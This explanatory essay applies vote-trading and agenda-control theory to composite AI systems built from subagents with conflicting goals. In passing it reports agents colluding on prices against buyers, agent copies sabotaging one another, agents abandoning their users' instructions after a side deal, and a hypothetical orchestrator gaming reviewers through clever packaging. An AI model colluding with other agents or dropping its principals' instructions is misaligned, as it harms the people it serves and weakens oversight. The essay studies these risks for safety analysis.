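# How composite AI systems built from conflicting subagents might logroll into extreme outcomes

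## What are composite AI systems, logrolls and extreme outcomes?

A composite AI system is one whose behaviour results from combining several models, agents or objectives. For example, a company may have one language model write its software and another check it, or send the same question to two rival models and compare the answers. Each part with its own objective is a member of the system, and a member inside a single model or agent is a subagent. The principal is the person or organisation the system acts for. Principals set up these systems and are affected by the results, but they usually take no part in what the members work out between themselves.

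Members of a group who have different objectives may reach a joint decision by trading. Political scientists call such a trade a logroll when members support each other's priorities on different issues. For example, one legislator votes for a dam in a colleague's district, and the colleague votes for her farm subsidies. Logrolling lets people who disagree each get what matters most to them, but it also has a reputation for producing budgets that nobody would have drawn up alone. AI systems could logroll their way to similar or worse outcomes only if their parts have separate objectives. In much of what people now call multi-agent AI, the parts don't have separate objectives, or it is unknown whether they do.

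### Which systems have members with separate objectives

The clearest case is a team of agents with different owners. An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps, for instance by running programs and sending messages. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent with a queue of jobs to run. All the jobs drew on one overnight computing budget, which was too small to run them all. By design, each agent had its own user's goal and the team had no shared one. With the model Claude Opus 5, agents that could message each other reached 30% of the value of the best possible schedule, against 64% for a single agent acting for every user. That gap is poor evidence of bad bargains, because low scores were associated with agents that never acted and with budget used on work that nobody finished.

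Agents in a team can have different roles without having conflicting goals. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied software teams in which a project manager divides up the work and coding agents write the pieces. By definition, everyone in such a team works towards a common goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Aligning AI Teams* with teams of one manager and eight coders, and state explicitly that their agents have no conflicting goals.

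The tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues set do contain a conflict. One team had to build a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, and the data made it impossible to do both. But the team as a whole was given both requirements. In the basic set-up, no agent represented the patients against another that represented the budget. When these teams sacrificed safety, it was largely because no agent took responsibility for it, which is a different failure from trading it away. One remedy the researchers tried comes closer to creating a member in the sense needed here. They made one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file.

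Other composite systems pool the outputs of several models or let the models vote. Microsoft's Model Council feature gives the same research question to a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic, keeps both reports whole, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. People usually combine models to make fewer mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models and found that, on tasks with checkable answers, a combination rarely beat the best single model unless the system could tell which model suited which question. Any gains came from combining models that fail on different questions.

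The members of a pool therefore differ in their errors. They may also differ in their aims, but this is a hypothesis. It has some support, since the models come from different companies, and *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that at least one model from each major provider behaves as if it were maximising a relatively stable moral utility function, meaning a consistent scoring of outcomes as better or worse. Even so, the two models in Model Council have nothing to bargain over, because the user reads both reports and chooses.

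Researchers also describe some single models as containing competing subagents. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) analysed the written reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems. They found far more clashes between viewpoints than in comparable models without reasoning training. In one chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning breaks off mid-argument with the objection that the molecule is not benzene. These clashes are disagreements about the right answer. Kim and colleagues also found that they become more common when training rewards only accuracy, which fits subagents sharing one objective at least as well as it fits a coalition of subagents with conflicting objectives.

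The stronger reading, in which the subagents want different things, remains a hypothesis. The essay *Coalitional agency* treats coalitions of subagents as perhaps the most natural form an agent can take. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, supply some mathematics for the idea but also prove that the same model can be split into any number of distinct subagents. We therefore can't infer which subagents, if any, are real just because a split exists.

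A designer can still put separate objectives into a single model on purpose. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), two copies of one model receive conflicting personas and negotiate until another model judges that they have agreed. The copies start from identical weights, and the prompt makes their objectives conflict.

### A trade between two agents

Suppose a company runs a coding agent instructed to pursue speed and a reviewing agent instructed to pursue caution. They have two decisions, or issues, to settle: how much testing a change must pass before it goes into the product, and how much access the coding agent has to the live customer database. Each issue is set on a scale from 0, the most cautious setting, to 10, the fastest.

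A member's ideal point is the outcome it would choose if it decided alone. For the coding agent that is 10 on both issues: no tests and unrestricted access. For the reviewing agent it is 0 on both. They also differ in salience, which is how much a member cares about one issue compared with the others. Say the coding agent cares three times as much about testing as about access, because waiting for tests is what slows it down, while the reviewing agent cares three times as much about access. If *t* is the setting for testing and *a* the setting for access, their losses are:

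- coding agent: 3(10 − *t*) + (10 − *a*)
- reviewing agent: *t* + 3*a*

Finally, the default, also called the status quo or disagreement point, is what happens if they do not agree. Let it be the company's current settings, 5 and 5.

| Outcome | Testing | Access | Coding agent's loss | Reviewing agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Logroll | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same trade backwards | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

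In the logroll, the reviewing agent concedes on testing, the coding agent concedes on access, and each halves its loss. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) uses a voting rule under which a member approves a proposal if it is closer to the member's ideal point than the status quo is. If we measure closeness by the losses above, both agents approve the logroll.

All of the gain comes from the difference in salience. If both agents cared equally about the two issues, with a weight of 2 on each, the trade would leave each with a loss of 20, the same as before the trade. The example also assumes that losses are proportional to distance. If the last few steps away from an ideal point added more loss than the first few, the agents would do better to stop short of the ends of the scale.

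A member whose consent is needed to change the default is a veto player. If both agents must sign, both are veto players. Shen and colleagues studied coding agents under a similar rule, in which they had to ask a fellow coder for approval, who could refuse. Other rules give nobody a veto. In the negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five language-model parties settle five issues with four options each, and a deal needs four of the five votes, so no single party can block it but any two can.

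Those five issues form a package, meaning they pass or fail together. The agents could instead carry out their logroll as a vote trade, exchanging votes on separate proposals. This is riskier because once the coding agent has voted to close off the database, the reviewing agent could break the deal and vote to keep the tests. The agenda setter decides which proposals come up, in what order and in what packages. In an AI system, this will often be a coordinating agent or a few lines of code.

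Some writers see trades like this as a protection against extremes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, discusses a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for rival moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true, and does what the delegates agree on. Alone, the utilitarian delegates might replace humanity with digital minds. The Kantian delegates care intensely about preventing that and much less about human wellbeing. So the utilitarians give up the replacement, the Kantians agree to maximise wellbeing, and people end up better off than under either group alone. The deal works for the same reason as the one between the coding agent and the reviewing agent. However, this is a thought experiment, and Hendrycks chose the delegates' priorities to make a deal possible.

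### Four meanings of "extreme"

People who worry that a composite system will reach extreme outcomes may mean any of four things, which require different remedies.

In the logroll in the table, each issue is settled at one member's ideal point, and each member gives way on one issue to get its way on the other. Both members like the result. The company may not, since it now ships untested code and neither agent counts the company's losses. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a comparable case from an experimental pricing game, in which competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The agreement suited the sellers, but any buyers would have paid higher prices.

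Overshoot is an outcome beyond every member's ideal point on some dimension that matters. Suppose the coding agent, deciding alone, would take six system permissions for building software, and the reviewing agent would take six different ones for inspecting it. If each backs the other's list, the system gets twelve. That is more than either agent wanted, although each may still prefer twelve permissions to a default of none.

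Drift occurs when the joint policy moves towards the position of the most extreme member. If three agents have ideal points of 2, 3 and 9 on the testing scale, a policy that rises gradually from 4 to 8 over several months has drifted. It has not overshot, because it never passes 9, and the agent at 9 prefers each new policy to the one before.

The remaining possibility is that every member ends up worse off. An outcome is Pareto inferior to another available outcome if it is worse for at least one member and better for none. The backwards trade in the table is Pareto inferior to the default because the coding agent gains access it hardly cares about, the reviewing agent gains tests it hardly cares about, and both end up worse off. Two veto players who understood each other's priorities would never agree to it. A Pareto-inferior outcome requires a misunderstanding, or a series of separate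 deals that each harm members outside the deal.

Extreme outcomes can also happen without a logroll or any other deal. Anthropic describes agents that had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, thirty times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Nearly any queue would have served the agents better, and a way to make deals might well have helped.

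For the members of a composite system, the troubling outcomes are those that every member ranks below an available alternative. Even the moderate default is Pareto inferior in this way, since both agents prefer the logroll. An outcome's distance from the middle is a poor test of danger, because the logroll and the backwards trade lie equally far from the centre of the scales, although the logroll is the best row for both agents and the backwards trade is the worst. It is also harmless in itself for an outcome to be no member's first choice, which is true of all three rows in the table and of compromises generally. A principal has more to worry about than the members do, because a deal can please all of them and still be bad for the principal.

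### What a member needs before it can bargain

Theories of bargaining and vote trading assume that each party has stable preferences over several issues and something to give up, and that its deals can be enforced. A part of an AI system that does not meet all of these conditions may behave badly, but the theories will not predict how.

Preferences are easiest to establish where a user has supplied them, as in the teams with separate owners. Where nobody has, there is little evidence of them. The finding in *Institutional AI* concerns moral choices and at least one model per provider, so many models may have no stable ranking of anything. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, point out that agents built on language models typically have no explicit internal record of their goals, so observers can only infer intentions from behaviour. Even if a model has firm preferences,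 it has no second issue to trade against when it votes on only one question.

To trade, a member must control something that another member values. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked on separate tasks with private deadlines while sharing one machine, on which only one agent could run programs at a time. The agents bid for turns and negotiated over the order. A place in the queue mattered much more to an agent near its deadline than to the others, and agents also offered test results in exchange for a better slot. But an agent has to take part before it can trade. In the shared-budget experiment, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

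Dignum and Dignum note that language-model agents usually lack a built-in mechanism for committing to deals. Some agents in *SCARCE* still gave up an immediate advantage to honour an earlier promise, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". But this depended on memory carried over from one task to the next, and it appeared mainly in recent frontier models. A package that combines both halves of a bargain can make the deal hold without memory, because neither side can get its own half without delivering the other.

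Agents can keep a deal with one another at their principals' expense. Anthropic told three copies of one model each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model that Anthropic tested, the copies soon began to sabotage one another. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, however, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers then handed the program over to the agent working in Rust. This was not a logroll, since only one issue was at stake. The agreement held because the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

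## How can deals that benefit the dealmakers leave every member worse off?

A deal between two members can harm a third member as well as the principal. If many pairs make such deals, each member will sometimes be the outsider, and it may lose more from other members' deals than it gains from its own. Economists and political scientists have studied this possibility since the 1960s, mostly with legislatures in mind, but their proofs apply to any voters who satisfy the assumptions.

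### The case for trading votes

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In a majority vote, a member who cares intensely about an issue has no more influence than one who barely cares. Buchanan and Tullock treated the right to vote on an issue as an economic good, which members can trade away on issues they care little about to gain votes on issues they care a lot about. According to Miller's summary of their argument in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977), trading generally leads to a better outcome than voting without trades, though not to the best possible one.

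The coding agent and the reviewing agent in the earlier example gained in this way, but they were the only two members. A traded vote can change the result for every member, unlike a loaf of bread sold to one customer, which leaves the other customers' dinners unchanged. Casella and Macé (2020) point out in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a review of the theory and experiments, that these side effects can be good or bad for members outside the deal. Nothing guarantees that the good effects will outweigh the bad.

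### Three trades that leave everyone worse off

In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) constructed a committee in which the bad side effects of vote trades outweigh the gains. Three members vote on six proposals, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. The table shows what each member gains or loses when a proposal passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0 to everyone.

| Member | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
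|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Every proposal has two supporters and one opponent. Without trades, all six pass and each member ends up with 2.

Member 2 mildly likes X and strongly dislikes Y, while member 3 mildly likes Y and strongly dislikes X. So member 2 trades its vote on X for member 3's vote on Y. Member 3 then casts two of the three votes on X and defeats it, and member 2 defeats Y in the same way. Each gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4, so its total rises from 2 to 4. Member 1 would have gained 3 from each proposal, so its total falls from 2 to −4.

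Member 1 can recover some of this by giving member 2 its vote on W in exchange for member 2's vote on Z, and both proposals fail. Finally, members 1 and 3 make a similar exchange on T and V, which also fail.

| Stage | Still passing | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | all six | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Members 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Members 1 and 2 trade on W and Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 |
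| Members 1 and 3 trade on T and V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both traders gain from every trade, but the combined result is Pareto inferior to not trading. In each trade, the two traders gain 2 each and the outsider loses 6. Every member trades twice and is the outsider once, so it gains 4, loses 6 and finishes 2 below where it started.

The outsider loses so much because only pivotal votes are worth trading, those whose transfer turns the winning side into the losing side. A trade can help both traders only if it changes results, so each must hand over such a vote. The traders must also be on opposite sides of both proposals, since otherwise they would have nothing to exchange. In a committee of three, the outsider is therefore in the majority on both proposals, and the trade makes it lose both. In a larger committee, some outsiders may gain from a trade while others lose.

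Member 1 cannot protect itself by refusing to trade. If it stays out after the deal on X and Y, members 2 and 3 can make another deal, on W and V, that raises each of them to 5 and pushes member 1 down to −8. This outcome is Pareto optimal, because any available outcome that is better for one member is worse for another. It is still arguably worse than 0 for everyone, and checking only for Pareto inferiority would miss outcomes like it.

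Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for the group but that systematic trading may leave everybody worse off. Their example is poor support for the first claim, because even the opening trade lowers the total payoff from 6 to 4, if we can add the members' payoffs together. The example does prove that trades between willing partners can leave all of them worse off. How often that happens depends on the members' preferences, and Riker and Brams chose preferences that would spread the harm evenly.

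### Where trading stops

Every trade changes which votes are pivotal, and so can open the way to new trades. Riker and Brams suspected that, without special restrictions, the process might never settle. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, set out the process precisely enough to find out. They assume that:

- the number of members is odd, and each proposal simply passes or fails by majority vote;
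- preferences are separable, meaning that how much a member wants one proposal doesn't depend on what happens to the others;
- votes change hands like paper ballots, so nobody can break a deal;
- members are myopic: they trade whenever they would be better off if voting took place immediately afterwards.

If members trade only in pairs and exchange no more votes than they need to change the results, trading always stops, regardless of the number of members and proposals or the order of trades. The proof gives each member a score, calculated by multiplying the number of votes it holds on each proposal by how much that proposal matters to it, then adding these up. In a typical trade, each member gives up a vote on a proposal that matters less to it for a vote on one that matters more, so both scores rise. Scores can't rise forever because the number of votes is limited. Some trades on proposals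 with lopsided majorities can lower a score, but only a limited number of these can occur.

The score measures what members hold, and it can move in the opposite direction from their payoffs. In Riker and Brams's committee, each member's score rises from 18 to 22 while its payoff falls from 2 to 0. Trading stops because every member has collected votes on the proposals it cares about most, but that does not guarantee a good result.

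After the last trade, no pair can improve on 0 for both of its members. All three together could get back to 2 each by returning every vote to its original owner. Casella and Palfrey prove that if any group may trade, including the whole committee, every stable outcome is Pareto optimal. Otherwise the whole committee could make a trade that everyone preferred, and the outcome would not be stable.

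But once the three members have returned to 2 each, members 2 and 3 have the same reason as before to trade on X and Y, so the whole sequence can begin again. Casella and Palfrey show that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome, and that the committee will eventually reach one if every possible trade has some chance of happening. In this committee, the result with 5, 5 and −8 is stable, so allowing larger groups to trade removes the outcome that is bad for everybody but still permits one that is very bad for member 1.

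A composite system whose agents can only message each other privately resembles the committee that trades in pairs. A shared channel would at least let the agents together undo a series of deals that had hurt them all, if they noticed the harm.

Foresight may not solve this problem. Members who could see that trading would end at 0 would refuse to start, but members 2 and 3 could also see that two deals with each other would bring them 5 each, which gives them a reason to trade. Casella and Macé discuss a version of the theory in which every trader compares its position at the moment of trading with the final result. They report that this makes matters worse in two respects. There may be no stable outcome that farsighted members can reach by trading, and if they do reach one, it can't be the Condorcet winner, the outcome that a majority prefers to each of the alternatives.

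The second of these results holds because the members who make the opening trade must strictly prefer the final outcome to the one the committee would have reached without trades. Trading therefore can't lead back to that no-trade outcome, which is always the Condorcet winner when one exists, for reasons given below. These conclusions depend on one definition of foresight, which Casella and Macé consider too demanding to be likely in practice.

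### What people did in the laboratory

In 1980, Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook reported ninety bargaining experiments with groups of three or five people. Participants could make binding commitments in eighteen of them. Nine of those eighteen groups first reached a Pareto-inferior outcome through trades, and five of the nine later moved to a Pareto-optimal one. The paradox largely disappeared without binding commitments. In one three-person game, for example, six of seven groups reached what McKelvey and Ordeshook called equitable outcomes.

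*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) cites these experiments as evidence that Riker and Brams's result is more than a theoretical curiosity. The numbers are small, but the effect of commitment fits the theory, which assumes that nobody can go back on a trade. A designer who lets language-model agents make binding deals to help them cooperate would also create one of the conditions for the paradox.

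Groups also did poorly at finding outcomes that a majority preferred to everything else. McKelvey and Ordeshook's *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core* reports a success rate under fifty percent in their vote-trading experiments. The "core" is the set of outcomes that no majority would want to overturn.

Casella and Palfrey (2017), in an experimental paper also titled *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested their account of trading with 85 students at Columbia University. Committees of five traded votes on two or three proposals. Everyone could see everyone else's payoffs, and before confirming a trade, its proposer saw what the result of an immediate vote would be. The market stayed open for two or three minutes, plus ten seconds for each completed trade. A computer then cast all the votes according to their holders' preferences.

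The students made 501 trades in 191 rounds. Trading ended at a stable distribution of votes in 76% of the rounds with two proposals and 64% of the rounds with three. Between 17% and 26% of trades, depending on the set-up, immediately made both traders better off. Random trading would have produced only 1% to 3%, but immediate mutual gain still doesn't explain most of the trades. More than 40% of trades in every set-up changed neither trader's payoff. Students often gathered extra votes on the proposals they cared about, even when those votes didn't change the result, and Casella and Palfrey suspect they did this as a precaution against later trades by others.

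As a useful side effect, the precaution left less to trade, because no single vote can change the result once one side of a proposal has votes to spare. Although the students traded a lot, the most common final result in every set-up was the one the committee would have reached without trading, which also had the highest total payoff.

The traders showed no sign of planning ahead successfully. On average, a trade was about twice as likely to leave them worse off in the final outcome as better off. Casella and Palfrey (2021) published the finished study with the same main conclusion, that the theory predicts where trading ends better than it predicts the individual trades.

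### When someone else writes the packages

The members of Riker and Brams's committee could have avoided this by joining the six proposals into one package. The package is worth 2 to every member, and a single yes-or-no vote on it leaves nothing to trade. Packages can also help pass good proposals that would fail on their own. Casella and Macé describe a committee in which each proposal brings one member a large gain and every other member a small loss. A majority rejects each proposal separately, although every member would be better off if all the proposals passed.

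Whether a package helps the members therefore depends on who puts it together. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) studies an agenda setter who has no vote and wants to pass as much of its own programme as possible. In the main example, the programme has three policies, and each of three members likes one and dislikes the other two.

| Member | Education | Gun control | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
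| 1 | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | +3 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 |

Separately, each policy fails two votes to one. All three together would leave every member at −1, so they would all reject that package. If the agenda setter combines education and gun control, members 1 and 2 each gain 1 and vote for the package, but the tax policy is left on its own and fails.

The agenda setter can do better by cutting each policy in half before combining the pieces. Câmara and Eguia assume that half a policy is worth half as much to everyone, which gives the following payoffs.

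| Package | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each package passes by two votes to one, and together they contain the entire programme, which all three members would have rejected as a whole. As in the three trades, every member gains a little from two and loses a lot from the third, but here the agenda setter did the logrolling, without any member proposing a deal to another.

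The members in this model make no mistakes, know one another's preferences, and vote strategically. A member who rejects a package worth +0.5 to it would not stop the other packages from passing, and would only leave itself worse off. All three would be better off if they could agree to vote everything down, but the two members who benefit from whichever package is being voted on would be tempted to break the agreement.

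Câmara and Eguia prove a more general result for majority voting. If a majority would reject the whole programme but accept some part of it, the agenda setter's best plan leaves a majority no better off than under the default, and possibly worse off. If a majority were better off, the agenda setter could add more of its programme to the packages and they would still pass.

Deals can leave every member worse off even when members agree on which policies are good. In another of Câmara and Eguia's examples, two members both value education at +2 and dislike gun control and taxes. Member 1 loses 1 from gun control and 6 from taxes, while member 2 loses 3 and 5. A package needs only one member's approval. The agenda setter pairs half of education with all of gun control, which member 1 is just willing to accept, and the other half with a fifth of taxes, which member 2 is just willing to accept.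 Together, the packages leave member 1 at −0.2 and member 2 at −2, whereas education alone would have given each of them +2.

An orchestrating agent that decides what its subagents vote on is in a similar position. Suppose it earns reward for every software change it gets approved, and any two of its three reviewing subagents can approve a change. One reviewer's goal is speed, another's is security and the third's is cost, and each planned feature serves one of these goals but works against the other two. The orchestrator could split up the features and combine the parts into changes that each satisfy a different pair of reviewers. It might not need to know the reviewers' goals, because trial and error may lead it to the same packages if it can keep resubmitting rejected work in new combinations.

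This is only an analogy. Câmara and Eguia's result does not apply to the managed software teams described earlier, because their members shared a goal. Software may also be harder to divide than spending, since half a feature is often useless.

One possible safeguard is to limit the agenda setter to a single package. Câmara and Eguia prove that this limit never hurts any member when all members rank the policies in the same order. In the example with education, gun control and taxes, the members rank them differently, and the limit would help two members at the third's expense. The agenda setter could offer all of education, all of gun control and half of taxes. Members 1 and 2 would be just willing to accept this package, which would leave them at 0 and member 3 at −2.5. Requiring unanimity would protect all three members here, because no package is acceptable to everyone, but it brings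 problems discussed in a later section.

### Majority cycles and the power of the agenda

Tullock believed that vote trading would also eliminate majority cycles, an old problem with majority voting. In a majority cycle, a majority prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Every outcome loses to some other, so there is no Condorcet winner.

R. E. Park showed in 1967 that if preferences are separable and a majority of members would gain from a logroll, there is no Condorcet winner. An outcome that goes against the majority's wishes on any proposal can't be the Condorcet winner, because a majority would prefer the same outcome with that proposal reversed. The only candidate left is the outcome in which the majority gets its way on every proposal, which is what happens when nobody trades. If a majority prefers the logroll to that outcome, it can't be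 the Condorcet winner either, and the committee is in a cycle.

Riker and Brams's three trades follow such a cycle. Two of the three members prefer each stage to the one before, and all three prefer the beginning to the end. In 1972, Joseph Kadane extended Park's reasoning to issues with more than two options. Miller resolved the later disagreements by distinguishing deals that a majority supports from deals that benefit only a minority. When preferences are separable and members vote on yes-or-no proposals, a profitable deal that a majority supports implies a cycle. A deal that benefits only a minority can happen without one, because the members outside it might still be able to outvote the traders if they organised.

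Cycles give power to whoever chooses the order of the votes. Suppose three agents must settle a system's daily computing budget and the number of software tools it may use. Agent A's ideal point is $40 and 40 tools, B's is $100 and 40 tools, and C's is $70 and 90 tools. Each agent prefers the proposal with the shorter straight-line distance to its ideal point. Starting from a default of $70 and 60 tools, an agenda setter puts three proposals to a majority vote, one after another.

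| Budget, tools | Votes in favour | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 60 (default) | – | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| 70, 25 | A and B | 34 | 34 | 65 |
| 15, 60 | A and C | 32 | 87 | 63 |
| 120, 120 | B and C | 113 | 82 | 58 |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. At the end, all three agents are much further from their ideal points than at the start. The final proposal also overshoots on both issues, since no agent wanted a budget above 100 or more than 90 tools.

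Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this can happen very generally. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* explains that, under his theorem, if every outcome can be outvoted, then all outcomes belong to a single cycle. An agenda setter can therefore lead a committee from any outcome to any other. The original theorem assumes that members judge proposals by distance, as the three agents do. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) used much weaker assumptions, chiefly that preferences change smoothly and that no two members' preferences coincide, even locally. He concluded that a suitable agenda can reach virtually any outcome, including ones worse for everybody.

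*Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, shows that it is generally much easier to move a committee towards the centre of its members' positions than away from it, so committees need not drift at random. They expect plausible agendas to end somewhere in the middle. Reaching a point far from the centre takes an agenda setter who is aiming for it.

McKelvey's theorem also assumes that members treat each vote as if it were the last. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast later found that members who look ahead can rule out many outcomes if the agenda setter must announce the full list of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) drops that restriction and lets the agenda setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Its introductory example has four options, with z as the default.

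| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Member 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Member 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Member 3 | y | z | w | x |

All three members prefer z to w. But with three rounds of voting, the agenda setter can propose y, then x, then w, and win every vote. The members foresee this, and they also foresee that if they reject y, the agenda setter will still have two rounds, enough to move from z to y and then to x. The opening vote is therefore a choice between ending at w and ending at x, and members 1 and 3 prefer w. They face the same choice in the other two rounds. The members can't credibly plan to reject every proposal, because in a final vote between y and z, members 2 and 3 would choose y.

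Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds always gets its favourite outcome, whatever the default, if for every other outcome there is an alternative that both the agenda setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when there are three or more issues and members judge proposals by their distance from an ideal point. An agenda setter can sometimes create the condition by adding an issue that the committee has already settled to its liking.

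The agenda setter in this model also benefits from a deadline. Its power is much weaker in models where members can reopen the question indefinitely, because they can reject a tempting proposal that would later lead to a worse outcome. An orchestrating agent that chooses each proposal based on the last vote and must finish within a fixed number of steps would have both advantages that Ali and colleagues describe.

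## Does efficient bargaining give moderate compromises or one-sided settlements?

The committees in the last section did badly because pairs of members traded at a third member's expense, or because an agenda setter chose what came up for a vote. Suppose instead that every member must agree, and that they bargain until their deal is efficient (Pareto optimal). Whether they meet in the middle depends on how fast each member's losses grow as the outcome on an issue moves away from that member's ideal point.

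### The same bargain with two kinds of preferences

The coding agent (A) and the reviewing agent (B) now have a third issue, so they must settle testing, logging and database access. Each issue has a scale from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (fastest). A wants 1 on every issue, B wants 0, and the default is 0.5. Each agent divides 100 points of concern among the issues as follows.

| | Testing | Logging | Access |
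|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Suppose first that utilities are linear, so that every step towards an agent's ideal point is worth as much as the step before. Meeting halfway on every issue then gives each agent 50 points. If A instead gets its way entirely on testing, B gets its way entirely on access, and they meet halfway on logging, A gets 60 + 15 = 75 points and B gets 15 + 60 = 75. This deal puts two of the three issues at an extreme, and no other deal is better for both agents.

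Suppose instead that losses are quadratic, so that each agent's loss on an issue is its weight times the square of the distance from its ideal point. Near one agent's ideal point, moving closer reduces that agent's loss only slightly but raises the other's much more. Moving testing from 0.9 to 1 reduces A's loss by only 0.6 points and raises B's by 1.9, so the agents do better to stop short of 1. If both agents count equally, the best setting for testing is 60/(60 + 10), or about 0.86. Logging stays at 0.50 and access ends at about 0.14. Each agent loses 16.1 points, compared with 25 if every issue is set at 0.5.

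That is only slightly more moderate than the linear deal. The deal at 1, 0.5 and 0 would leave each of these agents with a loss of 17.5 points, so it would still give them most of the available gain. If testing and access could each only be on or off, agents with quadratic losses would make the same trade as agents with linear utilities.

Economists call utilities concave when each further step towards the ideal point adds less than the one before, as with quadratic losses. Stronger curvature gives more moderate deals. If losses grow with the distance to the power 1.5, testing ends at 0.97, and if they grow with its cube, at 0.71. Utilities can also curve the other way, when a partial success is nearly worthless, and agents would then prefer to settle every issue at one extreme or the other. For example, if losses grow with the square root of the distance, each agent loses about 21 points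 when logging is set halfway, but an average of 15 when a coin toss decides the whole issue.

Researchers could find out which kind of preferences a language-model agent has by offering it a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Offered a setting of 0.5 or a coin toss between 0 and 1, an agent with concave utility takes the 0.5, an agent with linear utility is indifferent, and an all-or-nothing agent takes the toss. An agent's instructions alone may not show its preferences. A model trained on a reward that adds a fixed number of points for each test skipped need not end up with linear preferences, even though the reward is linear.

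### How many issues end up in between

When utilities are linear, efficient bargaining generally gives one-sided settlements. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019) proved in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* that *n* people dividing a set of objects, such as houses in an inheritance, can reach any efficient combination of payoffs while sharing at most *n* − 1 of the objects. Each of the other objects goes entirely to one person.

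For two agents, setting an issue at 0.7 is the same as giving A a 70% share of an object, so the result applies directly. In an efficient deal, A wins issues in descending order of A's weight divided by B's, which is 6 for testing, 1 for logging and 1/6 for access.

| Testing, logging, access | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 90 | 60 |
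| 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 0 |

Every efficient deal is either a row of this table or lies between two neighbouring rows, which differ on only one issue. The deal worth 75 to each side is halfway between the two middle rows. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor based Adjusted Winner, a procedure for two-party disputes, on a similar result.

The linear programming argument that *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (Segal-Halevi, 2019) makes for larger groups also works for shared decisions. Suppose five agents have reached an efficient deal that leaves five or more issues strictly between the ends of their scales. With five issues free to move and only four payoffs to hold constant, some combination of small changes leaves four of the agents' payoffs the same. The fifth agent's payoff can't change either, because then either the changes or their reverse would raise it without hurting anyone else, and the deal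 would not have been efficient. Because utilities are linear, the agents can continue in the same direction, with all payoffs unchanged, until some issue reaches an end of its scale. They can repeat this until at most four issues remain in between.

The limit constrains the settlement only when there are at least as many issues as members. Two agents who must agree on fifty settings can put 49 of them at the ends without loss to either. With fifty agents and three settings, the limit rules out nothing. If members' ideal points lie inside the scale rather than at its ends, and losses are proportional to distance, the same argument puts all but *n* − 1 issues exactly at some member's ideal point, so these settlements are one-sided even when they look moderate on the scale.

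With linear utilities, splitting every issue in half can be efficient only if the two agents weight the issues in the same proportions. If the ratio of one agent's weight to the other's is different for every issue, every efficient deal settles each issue fully in favor of one agent or the other, with at most one exception.

Having few shared objects suits people dividing property, because sharing a house is a nuisance. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi tested their method on real disputes submitted to the website Spliddit. More than half of the disputes had a fair and efficient solution with fewer shared objects than the limit allows.

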